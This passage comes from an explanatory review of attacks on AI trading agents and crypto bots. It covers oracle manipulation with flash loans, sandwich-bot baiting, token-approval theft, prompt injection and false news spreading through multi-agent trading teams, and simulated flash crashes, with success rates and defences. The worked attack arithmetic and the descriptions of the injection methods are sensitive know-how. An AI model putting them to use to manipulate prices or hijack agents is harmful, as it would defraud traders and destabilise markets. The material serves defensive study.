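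Ren and colleagues found no study that measures how well reconciliation works when someone deliberately corrupts an agent's records. It is also unknown how often reconciliation would interrupt legitimate trading, for example when the broker's record lags behind a recent order.

### Separate permission for transfers

Payments need the strictest check because blockchain transfers are irreversible. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose that the model should not be able to approve payments. The agent fills in a structured request with the asset, amount and recipient, and a separate program checks the request against fixed limits and any requirements for human approval. If the request passes, the program issues a single-use token for that exact transaction. The payment system rejects any transaction without a token. If an attacker changes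 the recipient after approval, the token becomes invalid.

The researchers compared three designs on 36 unauthorised actions and eight legitimate ones.

| Design | Unauthorised actions accepted | Legitimate actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Rules checked in the agent's own software | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate program and single-use token | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

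The second design caught payments that were too large, involved the wrong asset, came after the permission had expired, or lacked an approval. It missed injected overrides, outdated rules, reused approvals, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check.

The test used no language model. The researchers wrote the attacks as fixed cases and point out that a mandatory check should score exactly zero if it works. The result therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but it is not an estimate of how often the program would stop a real attacker. The eight legitimate cases are also too few to show how often it would block honest payments.

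Requiring separate permission is less useful against bad trades. An order for ten shares can be within every limit and still be based on a false record, as in the example above. The approving program would catch the growing position only if it read the true holdings from the broker. Gong and colleagues include the account's current state among the things to check, but the program will approve the wrong trade if that information is false.

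A simpler option is a fixed list of addresses the agent may send money to, or a confirmation by phone or email before each large transfer. Patlan and colleagues object that crypto users often pay new addresses, that an attacker might alter the list, and that confirmations defeat the purpose of automation. These drawbacks matter less for an agent that only trades shares. It can buy and sell within a brokerage account, so its owner can withhold permission to transfer money.

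## Manipulated prices and baited bots on blockchains

Blockchains provide better evidence about attacks on trading programs than most of the experiments described so far. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, adding one block of transactions at a time. Anyone can look up which accounts traded, in what order and for how much. The victims were also programs that their owners ran with real money, rather than research designs trading on recorded prices. A researcher can reconstruct a clean run by loading the ledger as it stood before an attack and replaying the block without the attacker's transactions, although this can't show how other traders would have reacted.

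The ledger records transfers but not the reasons for them. It shows the transfer from AIXBT's wallet, for example, but not whether someone had tricked the bot's model. It also does not give a success rate, because failed attacks are hard to recognise among ordinary trades.

### Prices set by a formula

Many exchanges on blockchains have no order book. A program holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone, at a price that depends only on how much of each it holds. Ignoring fees, the usual rule is

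x · y = k

where x and y are the quantities of the two assets and k is a number that trades leave unchanged.

For example, a pool might hold 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and $2,000,000 in stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth a dollar each. Then k is 2 billion, and the quoted price of one ETH, y/x, is $2,000. If a trader pays in $2,000,000, y rises to 4,000,000, so x must fall to 500 and the trader receives the other 500 ETH. The trader has paid an average of $4,000 per ETH, but the quoted price is now 4,000,000/500, or $8,000.

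If the trader immediately sells the 500 ETH back, the pool returns to its starting point and the trader recovers the money except for fees. At a typical 0.3% per trade, the fees for both trades total about $6,000.

In the meantime, any program that relies on the quote will price ETH at $8,000. Suppose a lending program lets people borrow up to 75% of the value of the ETH they deposit. An attacker who deposits 100 ETH, really worth $200,000, can borrow $600,000 and never repay it. The lender keeps the ETH but loses $400,000, nearly all of which is the attacker's profit.

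### Oracles and flash loans

A program on a blockchain can't fetch outside prices by itself, so it relies on a price oracle, a service that reports prices to other programs. An oracle may read one pool's quote or combine prices from several exchanges.

Some oracles let an attacker enter a false price directly. In April 2025, someone took about $7 million from KiloEx, a crypto derivatives exchange whose oracle didn't properly check who was submitting prices. The attacker opened positions at a false low price, closed them at a false high one, and later returned the money. Authentication would have prevented this, but it doesn't help when an attacker manipulates the market from which the oracle takes its prices.

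An attacker needs a lot of money to move the market, but only for a moment, and can borrow it through a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and if the repayment fails, the network cancels all of them, including the loan. The lender therefore doesn't need to know or trust the borrower.

In the example, the attacker would take out a $2,000,000 flash loan, buy 500 ETH, deposit a separate 100 ETH, borrow $600,000 against it, sell the 500 ETH and repay the flash loan. No other trader can act between these steps, so none can push the price back down by selling ETH at $8,000.

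### Averaging the price

The lender can protect itself by using an average of past prices. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so 150 blocks take half an hour. If one of them has a price of $8,000 and the other 149 have $2,000, the arithmetic average is

(149 × 2,000 + 8,000)/150 = 2,040

The attacker could then borrow only $153,000 against the 100 ETH, less than they are worth. If the average uses the price at the end of each block, a flash loan wouldn't move it at all, because the attacker has to sell the 500 ETH before the transaction ends.

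The disadvantage is that the average lags behind real price changes. If the real price suddenly halves to $1,000, the average falls by less than $7 per block and takes the full half hour to catch up. For the first 20 minutes, 75% of the average is more than the ETH is worth, so anyone could borrow at the lender's expense without manipulating the price. A shorter average would catch up sooner but be easier to manipulate.

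An attacker can also maintain the false price longer. Each block at $8,000 adds $40 to the average. After 17 blocks, or less than three and a half minutes, the average is $2,680, and the attacker can again borrow more than the deposit is worth.

Other traders make this expensive. After the first block, they can buy 500 ETH elsewhere for about $1,000,000 and sell them to the pool for $2,000,000. This returns the quote to $2,000, and the attacker is left holding 500 ETH bought for twice their value. The attacker must then spend another $2,000,000 to raise the price again. If this happened in every block, the attacker would lose about $17 million over 17 blocks, so the attack would be profitable only if the lender had more than that to lose.

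A single extreme price can also distort an arithmetic average. One block at $302,000 would raise the average to $4,000, though reaching that price would take a purchase of about $22.6 million. A geometric average, the 150th root of the 150 prices multiplied together, would rise only to about $2,068. An attacker could still raise it substantially by holding the price up for long enough, which is easiest with an obscure token that few other traders are ready to sell.

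### Mango Markets

One such token was MNGO, which belonged to Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used MNGO to take $110 million.

Eisenberg first traded with himself, using one account to bet that MNGO would rise and another to bet that it would fall. The bets were perpetuals, which are futures contracts without an expiry date. He then drove up the price by buying MNGO on the exchanges that Mango's oracle read. With opposite bets on 100 million tokens, for example, a rise from 4 cents to 40 cents would give one account a paper profit of $36 million and the other an equal loss. Mango's software let Eisenberg borrow other users' assets against the profit, and he could abandon the account with the loss. Using prices from several exchanges didn't protect Mango, because so few people traded MNGO that one buyer could move the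 price on all of them. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders.

A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so the ruling doesn't establish that manipulating an oracle is legal.

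The judge found no false statement to support the wire fraud charge. Mango's own software had measured the collateral's value, and the platform had no terms of service. Nothing at trial showed that using its "borrow" function meant promising to repay. Prosecutors have appealed. In a December 2025 brief described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they point out that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also compare Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans.

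The bank comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who lies on an online loan application can commit fraud even if no person reads it, but Eisenberg didn't enter a false figure, and the oracle reported prices from real trades. The argument based on the user guide is stronger, because it supports the claim that he promised something he didn't intend to do.

### How a sandwich bot makes money

Traders can often see Ethereum transactions before they enter a block, and whoever assembles the block chooses their order. Sandwich bots exploit this. When a bot detects a large pending purchase, it buys first, lets the purchase raise the price, and sells immediately afterwards. The table shows an example in the same pool, again without fees.

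| Step | ETH in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | The price is $2,000 |
| The bot spends $100,000 | 952.4 | 2,100,000 | The bot receives 47.6 ETH |
| The victim spends $100,000 | 909.1 | 2,200,000 | The victim receives 43.3 ETH |
| The bot sells its 47.6 ETH | 956.7 | 2,090,498 | The bot receives $109,502 |

Without the bot, the victim would have received 47.6 ETH. Traders can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount they will accept, since the bot then has to leave them at least that much. *Sandwich-Bot Slayer* (Oramas, 2026) estimates that these bots cost other traders a total of $60 million a year. The bots' profits are a form of maximal extractable value (MEV), the money that traders can make by controlling which transactions enter a block and in what order.

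If the victim's order disappears or changes after the bot buys, the bot may be left with tokens it can't resell. Bots therefore submit their purchase, the victim's order and their sale as a bundle, which the company assembling the block is supposed to include complete and in order, or not at all.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got around this protection and made about $25 million from sandwich bots in about 12 seconds. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers had planned it for months and studied how their targets traded, according to the IRS's *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain and stealing $25 million* (2024).

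The brothers ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns adding blocks to Ethereum. Most validators use MEV-Boost, software that lets specialised builders choose and order the transactions for them. A relay passes each block from builder to validator. It first sends the validator only a header, which summarises the block, and releases the contents after the validator has signed the header. This is meant to commit the validator to the block before it can read the trades.

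The brothers sent out eight bait transactions, and bots arranged their own trades around them. When the brothers' validator had its turn, it signed a header with two important fields set to zero. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that the relay didn't check those fields and released the contents anyway. The brothers then substituted their own block. The bots' purchases still went through, but the brothers now sold tokens where the bots had expected them to buy.

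The bait was so effective because the tokens' trading pools held little money. If a pool holds $1,000 and an equal value of some token, a bot that spends $100,000 there receives 99% of the tokens, worth about $990 at the original price. Anyone who then sells the same number of tokens to the pool receives the bot's entire $100,000. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

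The brothers' first trial ended with a deadlocked jury in November 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both of wire fraud and the related charges on 16 November 2026. According to DL News, prosecutors had argued that the brothers deceived others twice, by switching the bait from a purchase to a sale and by using the invalid signature to make the software reveal the block. The defence replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about their order in the block.

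Clarke found no material misrepresentation. The zeros in the header couldn't count as one, because the relay never checked those fields and would have behaved the same way without them. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared the case with Mango Markets. She also noted that the brothers hadn't traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, and left open whether they had broken other laws.

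Together, the two rulings give bot owners little reason to rely on US fraud law where a platform has no rules of its own. On a futures exchange, by contrast, a specific law prohibits spoofing.

### Forty-two profitable trades

Three years later, another attacker baited the sandwich bot JaredFromSubway without needing a validator. The bot accounted for an estimated 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum. It lost about $7.5 million on 20 June 2026, according to *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a report by the security company Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks.

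The attack exploited token approvals. To trade a token on Ethereum, a bot usually has to give another program permission to withdraw up to a stated amount from its wallet. The permission lasts until the program has used it up or the bot's owner cancels it.

The attacker created 66 tokens that imitated real ones, built pools for them, and set prices that offered the bot a small but real profit. In one early trade, the bot gained about 0.001 ETH, or roughly $2, but also approved the attacker's programs to withdraw real ether, which they did not do at the time. Over 42 transactions, the approvals grew from about 0.007 ETH to 92 ETH per program. The attacker then used the open approvals in a single transaction, taking about 1,475 ETH and $4.9 million in stablecoins.

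A test that scored each trade by its profit would have rated the bot's decisions as correct until the theft. The mistake was in the permissions, which don't appear in a record of trading gains and losses.

Blockaid argues that its product would have blocked the first approval because it had marked the attacker's programs as malicious. But it reports only that it marked them before the final theft, which may have been too late to block the earlier approvals. A safer rule is to approve only what a trade needs and cancel any remainder before the transaction ends. The attacker would have had no open approvals to use, even if nobody had recognised the tokens as fake.

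The owner is unlikely to recover the money. The attacker converted it into about 4,427 ETH and sent 1,000 ETH through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

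## How one false signal spreads between agents and through a market

Ten of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed in September 2026 pass free text from one agent to another, so a false report that misleads one agent can reach the others restated in that agent's messages. Systems that exchange no messages can also affect one another, because each one's trades move the price they all read.

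### One corrupted role in a team

Na and colleagues injected posts and false news into a system of agents organised like a trading firm. Analysts summarise market data, news and social media, then one debater argues for buying and another for selling. A trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. Each attack targeted only the news, the posts, one of the debaters, the trader or the risk manager.

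| What the attacker changed | Forced a sale | Forced a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the news articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| A tenth of the social media posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One debater's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| The text given to the risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Corrupting the trader worked least often, even though the trader comes just before the risk manager. The corrupted trader had instructions to do the opposite of what the analysts' evidence supported. Na and colleagues suggest that an uncorrupted risk manager may have rejected such proposals, but they did not test this explanation.

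Flooding the analysts with false news was less effective than attacking the risk manager. Raising the false share of articles from 10% to 80% increased forced purchases only from 19.1% to 30.6%. However, the attack on the risk manager also used an explicit override and inside access, so the table doesn't show that this role is easier to fool than the others. The weakness is that one agent both enforces the safety rules and makes the final decision. A separate program that checked the final order could still block an oversized purchase, but not a wrong purchase of a permitted size.

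### Four ways to connect three analysts

Na and colleagues then reduced the team to three analysts, one each for market data, social media and news, and connected them in four ways. In the first, the analysts decide by majority vote. In the second, they revise their reports after reading each other's, and the system then averages the results. In the third, they work in a chain, each passing its findings to the next. In the fourth, a single decision agent reads all three reports. The table gives success rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

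| Attack and aim | Vote | Revision | Chain | One decision agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news, to force a sale | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Injected posts, to force a sale | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Market analyst's instructions, to force a sale | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| False news, to force a purchase | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Injected posts, to force a purchase | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
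| Market analyst's instructions, to force a purchase | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

The top three rows suggest that a false signal fades a little at every step. Na and colleagues express this as a score of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of extra stages that combine or revise reports before the decision. A single decision agent scores 1, a chain 1/2 and revision 1/3. They assign voting a score of zero. They devised the score after seeing the results. Its correlation with GPT-4.1's average success rate is 0.85 across the four designs, but that is very few data points. Across all 240 individual runs of both models, the correlation is only 0.18.

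Voting was the worst design against two of the three attacks meant to trigger a purchase. With the second model, Qwen3-235B, false news triggered a sale in 29.0% of cases when analysts revised their reports, compared with 16.7% for a single decision agent. Reading a corrupted colleague's report can evidently spread the error instead of diluting it.

Even so, teams were manipulated less often than a lone agent with the same inputs. Across the three attacks meant to trigger a purchase, the success rate was 70.2% against the lone GPT-4.1 agent and between 29.1% and 48.1% against the teams. For Qwen, it was 87.9% against the lone agent and between 60.1% and 82.2% against the teams.

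### Why a majority vote fails

An attacker who wants a team of three analysts to buy needs two votes to buy. If h of the honest analysts already vote to buy, the attacker has to supply only 2 − h votes. For example, if the honest votes would be buy, hold and hold, changing one "hold" to "buy" makes the team buy instead of hold. If all three would have voted to hold, the team still holds after one vote is corrupted.

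On 44.6% of the days when the team would not otherwise have bought, at least one honest analyst voted to buy, which is almost exactly the 44.2% success rate of false news. Votes to sell were much rarer, and in the clean run the voting team sold in only one of 305 cases. A corrupted vote to sell therefore usually had no honest vote to support it. The very low rates in the first column of the table are probably due as much to the analysts' opinions in early 2026 as to the voting, and the pattern might reverse in a falling market.

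Corrupting two analysts' inputs raised the success rate to 68.7% for both false news and injected posts. The rate stayed below 100% because a corrupted analyst doesn't always vote as the attacker wants. For example, two market analysts with altered instructions forced a purchase only 12.9% of the time.

Voting also relies on the attacker having to corrupt each analyst separately. If all three read the same false headline, a single post may mislead them all.

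### A central summary, a chain and a debate

In their October study, Wang and Saxena kept the final trader uncompromised and compared three designs for the team that reports to it. In the chain design, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the central design, an aggregator summarizes three analysts' reports for the trader. In the debate design, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the full record. Wang and Saxena tested one false item of each of five kinds on eight stocks, with five repeats.

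| False information | Single agent | Central aggregator | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A vague shift in opinion | 38% | 0% | 3% | 20% |
| Selected indicators | 62% | 20% | 47% | 88% |
| Fake indicators | 88% | 3% | 28% | 78% |
| One conclusion from several sources | 88% | 10% | 53% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **9%** | **28%** | **74%** |

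According to Wang and Saxena, the aggregator and the risk evaluator compared the claim with other evidence and passed on a cautious summary. The debate turned the same claim into an apparent consensus, which the trader followed. The rates are 9.5% for the central design, 31% for the chain and 83.5% for the debate when each team is compared with its own clean decisions instead of the single agent's.

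Key words from the false story appeared in some intermediate agent's output in every run, even when the attack failed. Wang and Saxena conclude that the trader blocks the attack. But a word search can't distinguish a report that repeats a rumour from one that questions it, so the earlier agents may have done much of the blocking.

A team could also score 9% by paying little attention to any news. To check for this, Wang and Saxena compared clean decisions, and the central team matched the single agent on all eight stocks. But only one of those eight decisions was to trade, so a team that ignored the news could have matched the single agent almost as well. A better check would test whether the team still reacts to a genuine report of an arrest.

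The good result for the central design seems to conflict with Na and colleagues' finding that a single decision agent was the easiest to push into a sale, but the two designs differ. In Na's, the agent that reads the reports also makes the decision, while Wang and Saxena's aggregator only writes a summary for a separate trader. The attacks and models also differ, so an owner can't judge a design's safety by its name.

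### Poisoned posts about Apple

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a false signal survives each step by comparing each agent's numerical forecast with its forecast in a run without the attack. Counting changed decisions doesn't show this. The agents were analysts for social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator that combined their views. Together they traded Apple shares at recorded prices for November 2021. The attacker's posts were all negative and made up between 15% and 75% of the posts that the social media analyst read.

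The analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 at the lowest dose and by 1.41 at the highest. The coordinator's forecast fell by roughly half as much, because the other two analysts had read nothing false. Sua and colleagues also tested a single agent and three other teams. In the first team, two coordinators exchange views. In the second, one coordinator looks for reasons to buy and the other for reasons to sell. The third has three coordinators and a final agent that gives less weight to the one that disagrees with the others. The table shows the range across the five doses.

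| Arrangement | Change in the final forecast | Change in the month's return, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 |
| One for buying, one for selling | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 |
| Three coordinators | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 |

The team with opposed coordinators lost much less money than the team with one coordinator, although its forecasts moved about as far. A weaker false signal therefore does not explain the smaller loss. Chance may be part of the reason, since even posts with random opinions changed the one-coordinator team's return by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

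The results also cover only one stock in one month, and false pessimism that costs money when a share rises could save money when it falls. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the last two designs again lost the least. At the two highest doses, however, the one-coordinator team lost slightly more than the single agent, although Sua and colleagues describe the whole ranking as stable.

The researchers set the share of false posts directly. A real attacker would have to get enough false posts past whatever ranking or filtering selects what the analyst reads, which could be difficult if the share has to reach 75%.

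### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction can also tell the agent that reads it to pass it on. Wang and Saxena's September study models this like an infectious disease. If k agents read each message and each one obeys and forwards it with probability p, one infected agent infects an average of

R = k · p

others. The infection can keep growing only if R is above 1.

The values of p are published success rates for prompt injection. The lowest, 10.7%, is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. At that rate, ten readers per message give an R of 1.07 and a 14% chance that one infected agent starts an outbreak that never dies out. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%.

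These figures are probably too high, because the 10.7% includes all agents that obey an instruction, even if they would not forward it. If only half of those agents forwarded it, it would take about 20 readers to bring R above 1. Agents that belong to different customers may also never read each other's messages. But they do read the same prices, so a false signal can spread through prices without infecting any agent.

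### From model answers to a simulated market

Wang and Saxena studied this route with Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, the three models they had tested on old hoaxes. Each model answered three times in each of 108 situations. The situations covered every combination of nine recent price changes (from −6% to +6%), two positions (new or down 3%), three stocks, and two news conditions (no news or a false headline about an SEC investigation).

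All three models usually sold everything when they saw the headline, but they reacted differently to prices alone. Luna never traded on prices alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. After a fall, Gemini often bought if its position was new but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

These percentages became the probabilities with which simulated agents buy and sell. Every second, the price of the simulated stock changes by

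λ · (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ starts at $0.0004 per share and can grow fivefold when prices are volatile. The market also contains value traders, who know that the stock is worth $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

Steady selling of S shares a second therefore pushes the price down to about S/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy S shares a second. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%.

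Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents takes, with the agents deciding at staggered times. The false headline reaches 14 in every 15 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, about 373 sell a total of 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. By the same formula, the price should drop by about $5.80. The actual average drop was 9.6%, apparently because each agent sells all its shares in a single order, and λ rises when these orders bunch together.

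Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% within the simulated hour. After the headline, markets with 100 DeepSeek agents crashed in 2% of runs, those with 150 in 30%, and those with 200 in 92%. With 300 or more agents, including the main test with 400, every run crashed with all three models. The price recovered within minutes, but the owners of 400 agents had lost 5.2% of their holdings by selling low.

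Wang and Saxena let Luna make the decisions live in some runs, using about 10,000 calls, because a lookup table of probabilities might miss how a model reacts once its own sales have moved the price. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the table.

### Agents that sell because the price is falling

Agents can also worsen a fall that begins without false news. The simulated sale of 120,000 shares lowers the price by 2.6% by itself, but by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 4.6% with 400 Gemini agents. A larger sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, which resembles the flash crash of 2010, lowers the price by 9.2% by itself. DeepSeek agents deepen that fall to 17.3% and Gemini agents to 10.8%. Luna agents ignore price changes, so they don't amplify a crash, though they can start one after a headline.

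The price fell further when the agents made decisions more often. The larger sale lowered it by 35.9% when the 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because the value traders had less time to buy between rounds of selling.

### Pauses, halts and hard limits

US exchanges already limit sudden falls with a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the version Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

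The trading pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sell over about four minutes, so the average price falls during the sell-off and the limit falls with it. The simulation uses the 5% limit for large stocks, although its market is closer to that of a thinly traded stock. Smaller stocks have wider limits, which would make a pause even less likely.

Wang and Saxena also tested two controls that don't use a language model. An automatic halt blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within one minute. Hard limits stop an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and from trading at all once it has lost 3%. The table shows the average deepest fall when all 400 DeepSeek agents have the control being tested.

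| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

Hard limits work less well against the headline because agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of the headline runs with these limits still ended in a crash. US and EU rules already require some such limits for conventional trading programs. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU firms must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. These rules target failures like the one in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose faulty software sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, losing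 the firm more than $460 million. But in the headline crash, each agent sells only 300 shares that its owner already has, so the order would pass a credit check. The halt works better because it responds to the falling price.

A stop-loss order can protect one investor, but in this crowd the first stop-loss sales pushed the price down to other agents' limits and triggered more sales. Stop-losses at 3% made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The automatic halt didn't prevent this because stop-loss orders bypassed it. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that agents stop trading and keep their shares when they reach their loss limit.

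A drawback of halts is that the agents' own trades can trigger them in quiet markets. These halts occurred 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents.

When the stock's true value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of it. This suggests that a halt need not trap owners in a stock after genuine bad news, but the result relies on value traders who know the new value immediately, which nobody does after real news.

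### What the crash depends on

Wang and Saxena repeated the main test using DeepSeek's probabilities, changing one assumption at a time. The table shows some of the results. Most of these tests used 30 runs instead of 50, so the starting figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Change | Runs that crash, 200 agents | Runs that crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Value traders buy twice as much | 0% | 100% |
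| λ doesn't grow with volatility | 0% | 100% |
| The headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents split each sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investment styles | 4% | 100% |
| The agents use a mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The result for 200 agents is fragile, but the result for 400 holds under every change except the last, varied timing. That exception matters because customers' agents have no reason to share a cycle. With varied timing, a crash takes more agents, but 600 still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Real agents might also split their orders and follow different styles at the same time. Each test in the table changes only one assumption, so the table doesn't show how many agents a crash would need if these changes were combined.

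The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the depth of the market. In markets two, five and ten times deeper, 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents respectively caused a crash in at least 96% of runs. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but every simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock. If each held $3,000, the same crash would take at least 15,000 agents, or about a tenth of those accounts, all owning that one stock and reacting to the same headline.

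Whether a particular headline moves the market also depends on the model the agents use. The false AP message about the White House crashed the market in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents but had no effect on a market of Luna agents, which nearly always held instead of trading.

The other traders are the least realistic part of the simulation, because the value traders never believe the false headline and never run out of money. Real traders may sell on false news too, as they did in 2000, when Emulex lost more than half its value. But real bargain hunters might also buy more than the simulated ones, and in the simulation with 200 agents, doubling their purchases prevented every crash.

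## How a robustness percentage is calculated

To calculate a robustness percentage, testers must choose what counts as a success, which decisions to include, and how to combine the results of several attacks. Each choice can change the percentage even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

### What counts as a success

The broadest rule counts any change from the clean run. In their October study of false news, Wang and Saxena define the success rate of a false item A as

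ASR = (1/R) · Σ 1[π(m, x + A) ≠ π(m, x)]

Here π is the agent's decision, m the market data, x the genuine text and R the number of runs. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if adding A changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula gives the share of runs in which the decision changed.

Software can apply this rule exactly because it only has to compare two orders. Tests of chatbots are harder to score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant that the reply contained no standard refusal phrase, but in only 2.7% when a second model judged whether the reply was a real answer. In one group, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

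Even an exact comparison covers only the parts of the order that testers choose. Wang and Saxena compare the action and the number of shares but leave out the take-profit and stop-loss prices, which can have small, unimportant differences between runs. If an attack made the agent buy the same 100 shares with a stop-loss too low to be useful, the formula would count the attack as failed.

Leaving out part of the order matters more with options, as Wang and Saxena show in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026). A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. In their example, an agent that expects a stock to hold its value sells a put at $100, buys another at $95 as protection, and receives a net $1 per share. If the stock becomes worthless, the agent must buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses $4 per share, or $400. If a planted article persuades the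 agent to skip the second put as a waste of money, it could lose $99 per share, or $9,900. The agent is still betting that the stock won't fall, so a test that compares only the direction of the bet would show no change. Wang and Saxena propose comparing the largest possible loss instead.

A narrower rule counts only the changes the attacker wanted. In the October test of 22 false events, 543 of 990 decisions changed, 474 of them in the intended direction. Robustness is therefore 45% if all changes count and 52% if only the intended ones do. Also counting the 60 cases in which bad news made the agent cancel a purchase lowers the second figure to 46%.

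Under either rule, an agent can score well because the attack had nothing to change. Wang and Saxena tried eight attacks on five stocks and changed 58% of decisions when the agent owned no shares, but none when it did. An agent that owned shares sold them both in the clean run and under attack. This gives a robustness of 100%, which the researchers rightly do not treat as evidence of resistance.

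### Which decisions to count

Na and colleagues deal with this problem by leaving out decisions that already match the attacker's aim. Their formula is

ASR = (decisions changed to the target) / (decisions that differed from the target in the clean run)

In the main test, the agents chose to buy in 122 of 305 decisions without an attack, so an attack meant to force a purchase could change only the other 183. An attack meant to force a sale could change 225.

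The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The attack on the risk manager forced a purchase in 98.9% of the decisions that counted and a sale in 95.5%. As a share of all 305 decisions, sales rank higher, at about 70% against 59% for purchases, because the agents had planned fewer sales and so left more for the attack to add.

Here is an invented example of how the rules differ. An agent makes 100 decisions in the clean run, 20 to sell and 80 to buy or hold. An attack meant to make it sell turns 20 of the 80 buy or hold decisions into sales and changes 10 other decisions in other ways.

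| Rule | Successes | Decisions counted | Success rate | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 30 | 100 | 30% | 70% |
| Changed to a sale, where the clean decision was not a sale | 20 | 80 | 25% | 75% |
| Changed to a sale, out of all decisions | 20 | 100 | 20% | 80% |

The 70% figure suits an owner who objects to any interference. The 75% is better for judging how well the agent resists being pushed into unplanned sales. The 80% reflects the share of all decisions that became forced sales, but it favours agents that sell often anyway. If 90 of the 100 clean decisions had been sales, this score couldn't fall below 90%, however weak the agent was.

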